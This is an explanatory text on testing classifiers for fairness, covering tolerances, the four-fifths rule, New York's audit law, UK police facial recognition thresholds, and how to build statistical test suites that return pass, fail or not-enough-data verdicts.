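Testers can find another kind of subgroup, the people whom the tool rejects everywhere, by following each person across positions. Among applicants to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, more than expected if the decisions were independent. In a simulation where applicants applied more widely, they needed 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

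Bommasani and colleagues attribute the excess to employers' reliance on one vendor. They compared their results with an experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large US companies and rejections looked independent. But the researchers had made those applications equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Some of the excess could therefore reflect differences between applicants, which Bommasani and colleagues could not measure.

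A benefits agency could divide its audit set by local office, claim type and month, as well as by the claimant's characteristics. It makes sense to test each slice separately where a different official or rule governs each one, just as each employer's model governs its own decisions in hiring. For the remaining combinations, the agency can add office and claim type to the inputs of the residual models and search for any that matter.

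## Where do pass marks come from?

A thorough search through subgroups will almost always find some gap, so the agency must decide beforehand which gaps matter. A measure becomes a test only when somebody sets a tolerance, the largest error or gap that the test accepts. An FPR gap of 3 points passes with a tolerance of 5 points and fails with a tolerance of 2, and the data provide no basis for choosing between the two tolerances.

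Testers usually base a tolerance on a legal rule, the performance of whatever the classifier replaces, or the harm its errors cause. A legal rule is useful because a developer cannot loosen it after seeing the results. But few laws contain a number, and a single number for every use does not reflect how much is at stake in each.

Comparing the software with the previous system is realistic, because an agency that rejects its new software will go back to the old way of choosing claims. But the previous system can set a low standard. If caseworkers produced an FPR gap of 50 points between groups A and B, the software's gap of 46 points would pass. The comparison is also hard to make from ordinary records, which show errors only in the claims that caseworkers chose to investigate. The agency would need to have caseworkers and the software judge the same random sample of claims, and then check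 every claim in it.

UK police updated their face-search software in 2021. In Home Office tests the following year, the new version made seven times as many correct matches as before, but produced more false positives for women than for men, according to Wilding and Boffey in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. It would have passed a test that checked only whether it found more people than the old version.

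### A tolerance derived from costs

In the earlier example of a 30-day payment delay, claimants who made no mistake waited 13.7 days longer on average in group B than in group A. If the agency allows a difference of at most one day, the tolerance for the FPR gap is 1/30, or 3.3 percentage points. The software fails because its gap is 45.7 points.

Missed errors can also hurt claimants, if the agency later reclaims the money it overpaid. If the agency considers this as bad as a five-day delay, the same one-day limit allows an FNR gap of 1/5, or 20 points. The software fails this test too, with a 40-point gap that this time disadvantages group A. There is no reason for the two tolerances to be equal when one kind of error does six times as much harm as the other.

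A smaller tolerance also requires more data. If both groups have a true FPR of 10%, an equivalence test needs 617 correct claims per group to have an 80% chance of passing with a tolerance of 5 points, and about 1,390 with a tolerance of 3.3 points.

This method replaces a judgement about percentage points with one about days, which officials and claimants can discuss more easily. Somebody still has to choose the one-day limit, and the average is slightly misleading, because a one-day average delay means that about one more claimant in thirty waits a month. If a month without money makes some of them lose their homes, the limit should be stricter.

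The result also depends on whether the agency counts the burden on applicants. If it counted only its own staff time, it would accept far larger gaps. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, note that a system can save an institution money by shifting the burden of investigation, delay and appeals onto applicants, and they want audits to treat that burden as part of the system's performance.

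### The four-fifths rule

The best-known numerical tolerance comes from US employment law. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which cover hiring tests and other ways of choosing staff. Under the guidelines, the agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The formula is

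impact ratio = group's rate of favourable decisions / most favoured group's rate of favourable decisions,

and a ratio below 0.8 fails. An employer who fails can still defend the selection method by showing that it is related to the job.

The rule is easy to apply, but the ratio alone doesn't account for sample size and can miss large differences in rejection rates. Here are two employers who each consider 100 applicants from each of two groups.

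| Selected | Impact ratio | Four-fifths rule | 95% interval for the ratio | Rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 0.67 | fails | 0.19 to 2.3 | 96% and 94% |
| 80 and 90 | 0.89 | passes | 0.79 to 1.00 | 20% and 10% |

The employer who selected 4 and 6 may have done nothing unusual. A fair lottery that picked ten of the 200 applicants would fail the rule about 75% of the time, because any split other than five and five is at least this uneven and gives a ratio below 0.8.

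The employer who selected 80% of one group and 90% of the other passes the four-fifths rule, although applicants from the first group were twice as likely to be rejected. A rule based on the ratio of rejection rates would reach the opposite conclusion. The choice between the two rates matters most when unfavourable decisions are rare. If the benefits agency investigated 2% of group A's claims and 10% of group B's, the favourable rates would be 98% and 90%, and the impact ratio would be 0.92. A classifier cannot fail the four-fifths rule if it gives fewer than 20% of each group an unfavourable decision.

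Like demographic parity, the impact ratio does not use the labels, so a perfect predictor can fail. In the benefits example, a perfect predictor would have a ratio of 0.71. A ratio computed over many jobs can also pass while the ratios for some of those jobs fail, as happened in the study of the hiring tool sold by pymetrics.

The guidelines address some of these problems. They allow agencies to find adverse impact when the ratio is above four-fifths if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter in practice. Agencies may also disregard a lower ratio if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. If the second employer had considered 1,000 applicants per group and selected the same percentages, chance could not plausibly explain the gap, and the interval for the ratio would run from 0.86 to 0.92, entirely above 0.8. Agencies would still have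 to judge whether it is acceptable for one group to be rejected at twice the rate of the other.

A difference in rates is often a better basis for a tolerance than a ratio, because multiplying the difference by the number of people gives the number affected. A ratio is more informative when errors are rare, because a gap of half a percentage point can then mean that one group suffers nearly all of them. Reporting both groups' rates lets readers calculate either measure.

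### New York City's audits have no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires a measure but sets no tolerance for it. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of decisions, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among higher scorers. For example, two groups may be equally likely to score above the median but have very different chances of reaching the top tenth, from which the employer chooses.

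The law sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it publishes the figure, although it may be breaking anti-discrimination law. The law also does not require any comparison of error rates, which would need evidence of how well candidates did the job. Publication could still put pressure on the employers that do publish.

Few employers seem to publish audit reports. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a poor ratio therefore has an incentive to conclude that the law does not apply.

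The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

### UK police and the choice of threshold

UK police can use facial recognition software to compare a photo of an unknown suspect, called a probe, with about 19 million photos taken of people in custody. The software scores how similar the two faces in each pair are and returns the best matches above a threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software with photos of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and a database of about 180,000 custody photos.

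The test included 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not. When the person is not in the database, any match above the threshold is a false positive. The table shows how often false positives occurred, by the group of the person in the probe.

| Threshold | True matches found | FPR, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
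| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the threshold falls from 0.80 to 0.70, the difference between the Black and white false-match rates grows from 5.5 to 39.4 percentage points, but the ratio shrinks from about 140 to 4.4. A tester who limited only the ratio would therefore prefer 0.70, the threshold at which half of the searches for Black people produce a false match.

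The ratio at 0.80 is also very imprecise. The standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, as happens when all the false positives come from one person. A second such person could halve the ratio. The same weakness affects Wilding and Boffey's report that false positives were almost 100 times as frequent for Black women as for white women at certain settings. The difference between the two rates at 0.80 is more reliable, at 9.8 points with a 95% interval from about 5 to 15.

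Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false positives but lowered the true match rate unequally across ethnic groups. At 0.80, the software had found about 99% of the people in each group who were in the database. At 0.90, it found 97.9% of Asian, 91.3% of white and 86.9% of Black people, and only 83.0% of Black men.

A false match mainly threatens the person in the database, who may become a suspect, not the person in the probe. The laboratory therefore also estimated who would appear as the top false match if the probes resembled people arrested in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9% of these matches, although they account for about 1% of the arrests used in the calculation. Asian men would make up 27% of the matches and account for about 7% of the arrests, while White men would make up 29% of the matches and account for 69% of the arrests. The test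 database held equal numbers of photos from each group, so the shares of false matches would differ in searches of the police database.

#### What counted as a pass

The National Physical Laboratory considers a system equitable if its performance does not vary between groups, if the variation is not statistically significant, or if the variation is inconsequential for the people concerned. The second condition makes a small test easier to pass. In the laboratory's own test, which included only 60 Black women, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, and the laboratory considered this variation too small to be significant.

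A gap that small in the test could also be much larger in use, because every additional photo is another chance of a false match. The police database is about 100 times the size of the test database. If each photo carried the same independent risk, an overall FPR of 0.2% in the test would become about 19%, and the rate of 0.6% for Black people would become about 47%. Real photos are not independent, so these figures are rough, but they show that a threshold chosen on a small database may not be safe on a large one.

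Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey report that the National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the threshold enough to greatly reduce the bias, and that the share of searches returning a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. The council reversed the change the following month, after forces complained about losing investigative leads. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) gives a rate of 25,000 searches a month, at which the higher threshold would cut the number of searches with a potential match from 14,000 to 3,500.

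These figures include both right and wrong potential matches, so they do not show how many useful matches the police lost. In the laboratory's test, even a threshold of 0.90 lost only about 7% of the true matches, but the test photos were mostly clear. Blurred images from security cameras could score lower, so a high threshold could lose many more true matches. To set a tolerance based on the harm from each kind of error, the police would have needed to know how many of the missing matches had led to the right person and how many had sent officers to the wrong one.

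The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police now use, but the Home Office said that the software finds the true match in over 99% of searches at the operational setting. If that figure comes from the laboratory's test, the threshold is probably about 0.80 or lower. In that range, the FPR for Black people was at least 5.5%. The FPR for white people was a few hundredths of a percent or less only at the very top of the range.

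#### Human checks and the replacement software

The Home Office's defence depends on the laboratory's third condition, that the variation has no consequences. A trained user and an investigating officer must look at every potential match, and the police must find other evidence before they act. The laboratory did not test these checks. The government asked the police inspectorate to examine, among other things, whether the bias had affected anyone, according to a statement on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page.

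The inspectorate reported in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. Inspectors also found users searching with blurred photos or photos of several faces. They confirmed that the software was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

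These findings weaken the case that the gap is unimportant. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people officers questioned after a false match. Many searches could produce a false match. Police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to inspectorate figures cited in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face-comparison software.

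The Home Office has bought a replacement. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers and reported no errors for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on the new software's scale. Gaps between groups appeared outside this range. At a threshold of 7727, for example, the software found 95.3% of Black men but 90.2% of Black women.

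The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new software as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". That claim is stronger than the test supports. Even if none of 60 Black women has a false match, the photos of up to about 6% of Black women could still produce one, according to the exact interval used for small groups. The result also applies only to a range of thresholds and a database of 180,000 photos. The new software still did much better than the old software, which made at least one kind of error at every threshold on the same test.

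### What the law requires now

Under the US legal principle of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful because it disproportionately harms a group, even if nobody intended the harm. The Supreme Court accepted the principle in employment cases in 1971, and Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. In April 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed the principle from its rules for organisations that receive federal funds. The order did not change Title VII, so workers themselves can still sue employers and use impact ratios as evidence.

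In November 2026 the UK Home Office announced that the police may use only technologies that have been rigorously and independently tested for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against forces that break the rules. The announcement sets no tolerance and leaves the standards to a future code of practice. The replacement software is due to be available to forces in 2027.

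The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Providers must examine their data for possible biases, achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and pass a conformity assessment. Some organisations that use the systems must also assess the effects on fundamental rights. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

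The Act requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose, but it does not set a maximum error or gap. A company selling software to the benefits agency would therefore have to choose its own tolerances, and be able to justify them, before it saw the results.

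## How is a test suite built around these properties?

The company selling software to the benefits agency will release many versions of it, and each version needs the same tests. Programmers run these tests with a test suite, a collection of automatic checks. An ordinary check needs only one input. For example, if a function that adds up a claimant's income returns £410 when the total is £400, it has a bug.

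For an output property, the expected result is a statement about a population, such as "the FPRs of groups A and B differ by at most 3.3 percentage points". The check uses only a random sample of claims, so a classifier that has the property can fail the check, and one that lacks it can pass.

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on unchanged code. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022) describes how tests of machine-learning software become flaky when a computed value happens to fall outside the range the developers expected. Careful design makes this rare. *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) reports running 123 tests of statistical models 200 times each. Most could have been flaky in theory, but only six were.

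Chance errors are harder to notice when the audit set stays the same, because a classifier tested on the same records normally gets the same verdict on every run, even if the verdict is wrong. Only new records can reveal the mistake, so the tester has to calculate the risk of a wrong verdict in advance.

### What each check must fix in advance

Here is a full specification of one check for the benefits agency. Its tolerance comes from the one-day limit on the average difference in payment delays.

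| Item | FPR check |
|---|---|
| Population | claims the agency receives, represented by a random sample from the last quarter |
| Slice | groups A and B |
| Measure | group B's FPR minus group A's |
| Threshold | investigate claims that score above 0.5 |
| Tolerance | 3.3 points in either direction |
| False-alarm rate | at most 2.5% |
| Smallest violation to catch | a gap of 10 points, at least 80% of the time |

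If the team leaves an item undecided, someone can later set it to turn a failure into a pass. For example, with a threshold of 0.7, the agency would investigate nobody, so the FPR gap would be zero.

The last item determines how much data the check needs, by the sample-size formulas given earlier. If group A's FPR is about 10%, a check on 1,000 claims per group will detect gaps of 9.2 points or more at least 80% of the time, so the agency has enough data to detect its target gap of 10 points.

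The same sample is too small to show that a classifier is acceptable. If the FPR were 10% in both groups, the 95% margin for the gap would be 3.4 points. That is wider than the tolerance, so the classifier could not pass even with an observed gap of zero. For an 80% chance of passing, the agency would need about 1,700 correct claims per group. (The earlier figure of 1,390 allowed a 5% risk of wrongly passing a classifier, instead of 2.5%.)

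### Three verdicts

A check should return one of three verdicts. It passes the classifier if the whole 95% interval lies within the tolerance, fails it if the whole interval lies outside, and otherwise reports that there is not enough data. The risk of failing an acceptable classifier is then at most about 2.5%, and so is the risk of passing an unacceptable one.

With only two verdicts, the team has to count an unclear result as a pass or a failure. Suppose the FPR is 10% in group A and 15% in group B, a gap of 5 points, which exceeds the tolerance. With 1,000 claims per group, the interval for the gap lies wholly outside the tolerance only about 13% of the time. If unclear results counted as passes, the suite would approve this classifier the other 87% of the time. If they counted as failures, it would reject every classifier with an FPR of 10% in both groups, even though they have no gap.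 A third verdict lets the team mark the result as unclear and collect more labels.

*Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that works this way. Continuous integration is the practice of automatically testing every change to a program before accepting it. One example condition requires a quantity to be below 10%, with an error tolerance of 1 percentage point. The condition is true if the estimate is below 9%, false if it is above 11%, and unknown in between. The team using the system must state beforehand whether to accept or reject the new version if the result is unknown.

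Tang and colleagues calculate a lower confidence bound for the gap, which can be informative even when the test result is unclear. If the bound is above zero but below the tolerance, the data show that a gap exists but not that it exceeds the tolerance. A report should mention this next to the verdict.

### A suite for the benefits agency

Suppose the 2,000 claims in the benefits example are a random sample from a much larger caseload. The suite below checks calibration within groups, the FPR gap, the PPV gap, and whether the new version is worse than the previous one.

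```
claims    = random sample of last quarter's claims, all of them checked
threshold = 0.5
margin(x) = 1.96 × standard error of x

verdict(x, tolerance):
    PASS             if |x| + margin(x) ≤ tolerance
    FAIL             if |x| − margin(x) > tolerance
    NOT ENOUGH DATA  otherwise

check 1: calibration within groups
    for each group g and each score s:
        x = share of g's claims scored s that contain errors, minus s
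        verdict(x, 10 points)

check 2: FPR gap
    x = FPR(B) − FPR(A)
    verdict(x, 3.3 points)

check 3: PPV gap
    x = PPV(B) − PPV(A)
    verdict(x, 10 points)

check 4: comparison with the previous version
    for each group g:
        x = FPR(g, new version) − FPR(g, old version), same claims
        PASS             if x + margin(x) ≤ 2 points
        FAIL             if x − margin(x) > 2 points
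        NOT ENOUGH DATA  otherwise

if a check has several parts:
    FAIL             if any part fails
    PASS             if every part passes
    NOT ENOUGH DATA  otherwise
```

Check 1 is this simple only because the score takes two values. For a score with more values, the team would replace it with one of the calibration tests described earlier.

| Check | Result in points, with 95% margin | Tolerance | Verdict |
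|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 0 at both scores in both groups, ±3 to ±6 | 10 | pass |
| FPR gap | 46 ± 5 | 3.3 | fail |
| PPV gap | 0 ± 7 | 10 | pass |
| Change in FPR, group A | −0.3 ± 1.0 | rise of 2 | pass |
| Change in FPR, group B | −2.0 ± 2.8 | rise of 2 | pass |

The tolerances for calibration and PPV are invented, and changing them can change the results. With a PPV tolerance of 5 points, check 3 would report insufficient data because its margin is 7 points.

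Comparing two versions on the same claims is more precise than using a separate sample for each. In group B, the old version investigated 310 of the 500 correct claims and the new one investigated 300. The new version added 20 claims, dropped 30 and treated the other 450 as before. Those 450 add no noise to the difference, so its margin of error is 2.8 points, compared with 6.0 for two separate samples of the same size.

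Renggli and colleagues use the same idea to save labels. To compare the accuracy of two versions, a team has to label only the records on which the versions disagree, and it can find those records without labels. If the versions disagree on 10% of records, about 2,200 labels are enough to measure the change in accuracy to within 1 percentage point with 99.99% reliability. Their system supported only accuracy and the share of changed predictions, so a team would have to extend it to cover group error rates.

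Comparing the new version only with the previous one is not enough. The old version had an FPR gap of 47 points, so the new one can pass check 4 and still be very unequal. A series of releases that each raised the FPR by just under 2 points could also pass every time, if the samples were large enough. Also comparing each release with a fixed early version would reveal the accumulated rise.

### Which checks block a release

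The suite has passed three checks and failed the FPR check. If the team has not already decided what a failure means, this is a bad time to decide. Someone can argue that most checks passed and that the new version is slightly better than the one in use, and the team may then treat the FPR failure as a warning instead of a reason to block the release.

For each check, the team should therefore decide beforehand whether a failure blocks the release, whether a lack of data also blocks it, and who may make an exception. It should also decide what to do about the version in use, because blocking the new software leaves the old version running with its 47-point gap. The agency may need to suspend automatic selection or have caseworkers review group B's claims until a better version is ready.

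A blocking check also gives developers a reason to look for the easiest way to pass it. They could close the FPR gap by investigating only 24% of group B's higher-risk claims, but this would raise group B's FNR to 79%, as calculated earlier. Calibration and PPV would not change, and none of the four checks measures missed errors. An FNR check with the 20-point tolerance derived earlier would catch this, because the FNR gap would be 29 points with a margin of 7.

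### False alarms across a suite

If a suite runs 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. At 2.5% each, it is 40%.

These figures apply when each check tests for a gap of exactly zero and every true gap is zero. If the checks allow a tolerance, the figures describe the worst case, in which every true gap equals its tolerance. Tang and colleagues proved that, for any fixed gap below the tolerance, their test's false-alarm rate approaches zero as the sample grows. A classifier whose gaps are well below their tolerances therefore causes few false alarms, which is another reason to allow them.

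The benefits suite makes eight comparisons, four of them for calibration, so its overall false-alarm rate could reach 20%. The team can keep it below 5% with the Bonferroni correction, which here widens the margin for failures from 1.96 to 2.5 standard errors. The FPR check still fails, with a gap of 46 points and a margin of 6.

Passes don't need this correction if the release must pass every check. A classifier with an unacceptable FPR gap has at most a 2.5% chance of passing the FPR check, and adding other checks cannot raise its chance of passing them all above that. But extra checks make a good classifier more likely to fail at least one. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent comparisons, it passes all eight only 43% of the time. It therefore makes sense to keep the list of blocking checks short and to search the remaining subgroups with a method that limits the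 share of false discoveries.

### How an audit set wears out

Suppose a developer submits 32 versions whose FPR gaps are all slightly above the tolerance. Each has up to a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes could be as high as 56%. The developer would then release that version, perhaps believing that the last change had solved the problem.

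This can happen even if the developer never sees the records, because each verdict reveals a little about them. Renggli and colleagues calculate how many labels compensate for the leak. To measure accuracy to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, their basic method needs

labels = [ln(number of possible histories) + ln(1/δ)] / (2ε²).

A developer who learns whether each of 32 versions passed can react differently to each of the 2^32 possible sequences of verdicts. If the developer learns nothing, the calculation has to cover only the 32 versions. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001, the requirements are as follows:

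| What the developer learns | Labels | How long the audit set lasts |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 2,536 | 32 versions |
| every verdict | 6,279 | 32 versions |
| every verdict, with a new audit set after the first pass | 2,536 | until the first pass, or 32 versions |

With ε = 0.01, revealing every verdict takes about 157,000 labels. Renggli and colleagues consider 30,000 to 60,000 labels per 32 versions reasonable for many teams, since two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. A benefits agency cannot label that quickly, because somebody has to check a claim for each label.

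The agency can make its labels last longer by giving developers a separate set of records for everyday work and using the audit set only for versions they intend to release. It should also decide in advance how many times it will use the audit set. After that, developers can have the set for everyday work and the agency can draw a new one.

When successive versions of a model are tested on the same data, a Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary, because the versions usually make similar predictions and their test results are correlated. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, studied corrections that account for this correlation. These corrections approved substantially more beneficial updates than Bonferroni did, while still controlling the rate of approving unacceptable ones.

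### Testing the suite itself

A suite may always pass because the classifier is good, or because the suite has a bug or too little data. The team can check by injecting faults, that is, by deliberately damaging the classifier's outputs in known ways and counting how often the suite detects the damage. Software engineers call a similar technique mutation testing. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) judges automatically written checks partly by how many deliberate changes they detect.

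Ordinary software tests can catch some faults without statistical testing, such as code that divides the false positives by the number of investigations. Given the 2,000 claims in the benefits example, the code must return FPRs of exactly 14.3% and 60%. Swapping the group labels must change the sign of the gap.

To measure the suite's power, the team draws many samples of 1,000 claims per group, adds the same fault to each sample and counts how many fail the suite. The table gives the expected results for the benefits suite, calculated with the normal approximation.

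| Injected fault | Check | Samples that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Group B's scores of 0.6 become 0.75 | calibration | 80% |
| Group A's scores of 0.6 become 0.75 | calibration | 36% |
| FPR is 10% in group A and 20% in group B | FPR gap | 88% |
| FPR is 10% in group A and 15% in group B | FPR gap | 13% |
| In group A, a score of 0.6 is 20 points too low for women and 20 too high for men | calibration | almost none |

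The same calibration error is much harder to detect in group A, because only 250 of its claims score 0.6, compared with 750 in group B. More data would solve that problem. However much data there is, detecting the last fault, the earlier example of errors that cancel out, requires an additional slice by sex.

The team should also run the suite on samples without a fault, with labels simulated from the scores as in T-Cal, and count the false alarms. Fault injection measures how well a suite detects the faults that somebody thought of, so a high score is weak evidence that the suite will detect other faults.

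### Tests that change an attribute

Tests that change one attribute of an input can also run automatically. Sainyam Galhotra, Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou introduced a program for this, Themis, in their 2017 paper *Fairness Testing*. Themis generates inputs from a description of the valid values, varies an attribute such as race while keeping everything else the same, and reports the share of inputs for which the decision changes.

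Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 programs, 12 of which came from earlier work on avoiding discrimination. Some techniques meant to remove discrimination failed, and in the worst cases discrimination affected up to 98% of the inputs in part of the input space.

Equal selection rates can hide discrimination. A loan program might favor one race in some decisions and another race in others, so that the effects cancel out. Or it might lend to a random 30% of one racial group and to the 30% of another with the most savings. If savings predict repayment, comparing error rates would probably expose the second program, because choosing at random leads to more mistakes than choosing by savings, but it would not necessarily expose the first.

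A test that changes only an attribute can also miss large group differences. Suppose the agency's software never receives the claimant's group but uses the number of jobs held in the past year, which tends to be higher in group B. Changing the group then never changes the score, yet the FPR gap could still be 46 points. Galhotra and colleagues mention Amazon's 2016 choice of areas for free same-day delivery, which did not use race explicitly but excluded minority neighbourhoods because other inputs were correlated with race.

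| Behaviour of the software | Changing the attribute | Comparing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Uses an input correlated with group | finds nothing | can find unequal error rates |
| Investigates only women at one office and only men at another | finds it | can miss it unless the tester separates the offices |
| Gives everyone a score that is 0.2 too high | finds nothing | calibration check finds it |

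Changing an attribute can also create an impossible input, such as a man's claim for maternity benefit. The program's response to such an input may not matter, so testing it can cause false alarms, as *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues, 2025) points out. *How Fair is Software Fairness Testing?* (Barcomb, Licorish and colleagues, 2026) notes that tests of a single attribute can miss problems that affect only people with a certain combination of attributes, and that small changes in phrasing can alter the results.

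Much research followed Themis, and the 2022 survey *Fairness Testing* covers 100 papers. Some of this work, such as *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (2022), focuses on generating inputs for which changing an attribute changes the decision. These inputs help find bugs, but because the search targets bad cases, it does not show how common they are among real claimants. To estimate that, an agency should change the attribute on a random sample of real claims.

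### What current tools compute

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) catalogued 390 tools used or intended for auditing AI. For group fairness, however, Smith, Gao and Gronsbell (2025) write in *fairmetrics* that existing software gives only point estimates or charts, without any measure of uncertainty. Their own package, for the statistical language R, adds 95% intervals for both differences and ratios, calculated by resampling the audit set (the bootstrap).

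Their example is a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die within 28 days. The results show why intervals matter.

| Rate | Women | Men | Gap in points, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR | 36% | 58% | −22 (−37 to −7) |
| FPR | 7% | 3% | 4 (1 to 7) |
| PPV | 64% | 69% | −5 (−21 to 11) |

The package reports evidence of a violation when the interval for a gap excludes zero, so it would flag the FNR and FPR gaps. With a tolerance of 5 points, the FNR gap would fail, but there would not be enough data to judge the other two.

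The package handles only two groups and two labels. It assesses calibration by comparing the groups' Brier scores, which also depend on refinement, so a tester who wants to check calibration within groups needs another tool.

*Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Yang, 2026) describes a monitoring system that computes four versions of ECE, along with bootstrap intervals for group gaps. According to the paper's comparison of existing tools, Amazon SageMaker, Evidently AI and HELM partly support the combination of fairness measures and bootstrap intervals, and Alibi Detect does not.

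Intervals can mislead if the tester chooses the wrong measure. In Yang's synthetic data, the highest and lowest selection rates among three groups differed by only 1 point, and the bootstrap interval for that difference ran from 0.5 to 5.4 points. The interval excludes zero, but this is not evidence of a real gap, because the highest rate minus the lowest can never be negative and noise makes it positive. An interval for the signed difference between two groups chosen in advance avoids the problem.

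Yang's system also hides results for groups with fewer than 30 records by default, to prevent noisy alerts and protect privacy. In a test on census income data, raising this minimum to 500 removed two racial groups and reduced the reported gap in selection rates from 33 points to 29, although the classifier had not changed. A report should therefore list hidden groups as having too little data, so that readers don't mistake the smaller gap for an improvement.

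### What practitioners do

De Souza Santos and colleagues interviewed 22 people who worked on four AI projects at a large South American software company in mid-2024. Most of the teams' fairness testing was improvised. Data scientists usually tried some cases, adjusted the model and tried again, while professional testers had a limited role. The interviewees mentioned general measures such as accuracy, precision (another name for PPV) and recall (the true positive rate). Some also altered images or created artificial data to represent people missing from their datasets.

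They said they lacked time, diverse data, clear metrics and specialised tools. One said pressure for quick results had prevented the team from investigating possible bias in depth. Several had not tested how their models would respond to large changes in the data. All 22 worked for one company, so the study cannot show how common these problems are, but it describes in detail what might stop a team from building a suite.

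Research on software fairness may not be helping developers much. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) reviewed 95 studies and found that 82 had only academic authors. Nepomuceno and Petrillo rated only 11 of the proposed solutions as close to or already in practical use. This might explain why developers say they have no audit tools suited to their work, even though hundreds exist.

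### When the same model gives different verdicts

A test suite usually assumes that a fixed model always gives the same record the same decision. But different processors and software round numbers differently, which can change the decision when a score is very close to the threshold.

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how much the way a computer runs a model affects fairness audits. They varied only this, keeping the models, records, thresholds and audit code the same. Their data covered income, employment, mortgage lending and hospital readmission. They tested three types of conventional model and two language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters, on processors from NVIDIA, AMD and Apple.

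The experiment had two tiers. The first changed only the arithmetic and left the stored model identical. The second used common methods for running models faster with less precise numbers. These methods can also change the model's weights or the software that runs it, so Zhang and Chu attribute differences in the second tier to the whole configuration, not to arithmetic alone.

Switching from 64-bit to standard 32-bit arithmetic changed none of the smaller language model's 204,204 decisions. A faster, less precise mode called TF32 changed 41 decisions on one NVIDIA processor and 39 on another. Only 38% of the decisions that changed on either processor changed on both, so the hardware partly determined who was affected. The 8-bit format FP8 changed 3,654 decisions, or 1.8%.

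Zhang and Chu set a tolerance of 5 points for group gaps and decided pass or fail from the point estimate alone. No first-tier change reversed a verdict in their planned tests, but when they later weighted the records to represent the surveyed population, TF32 moved one gap from 4.999 points to just over 5. Some second-tier configurations did reverse verdicts, including two on the gap between men and women in the larger language model's predictions of who was employed.

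| Configuration | People selected | Gap in selection rates | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 44.7% | 5.7 (fail) | 5.2 (fail) |
| FP8 | 54.4% | 4.2 (pass) | 3.9 (pass) |
| FP8, selecting as many people as 32-bit | 44.7% | 5.4 (fail) | 4.8 (pass) |

The equalized-odds gap is the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. FP8 appears to reduce both gaps, but part of the reduction comes from selecting more people. When the number selected was held constant, the remaining changes were small enough to be noise. Zhang and Chu stress that they have not shown FP8 to be fairer.

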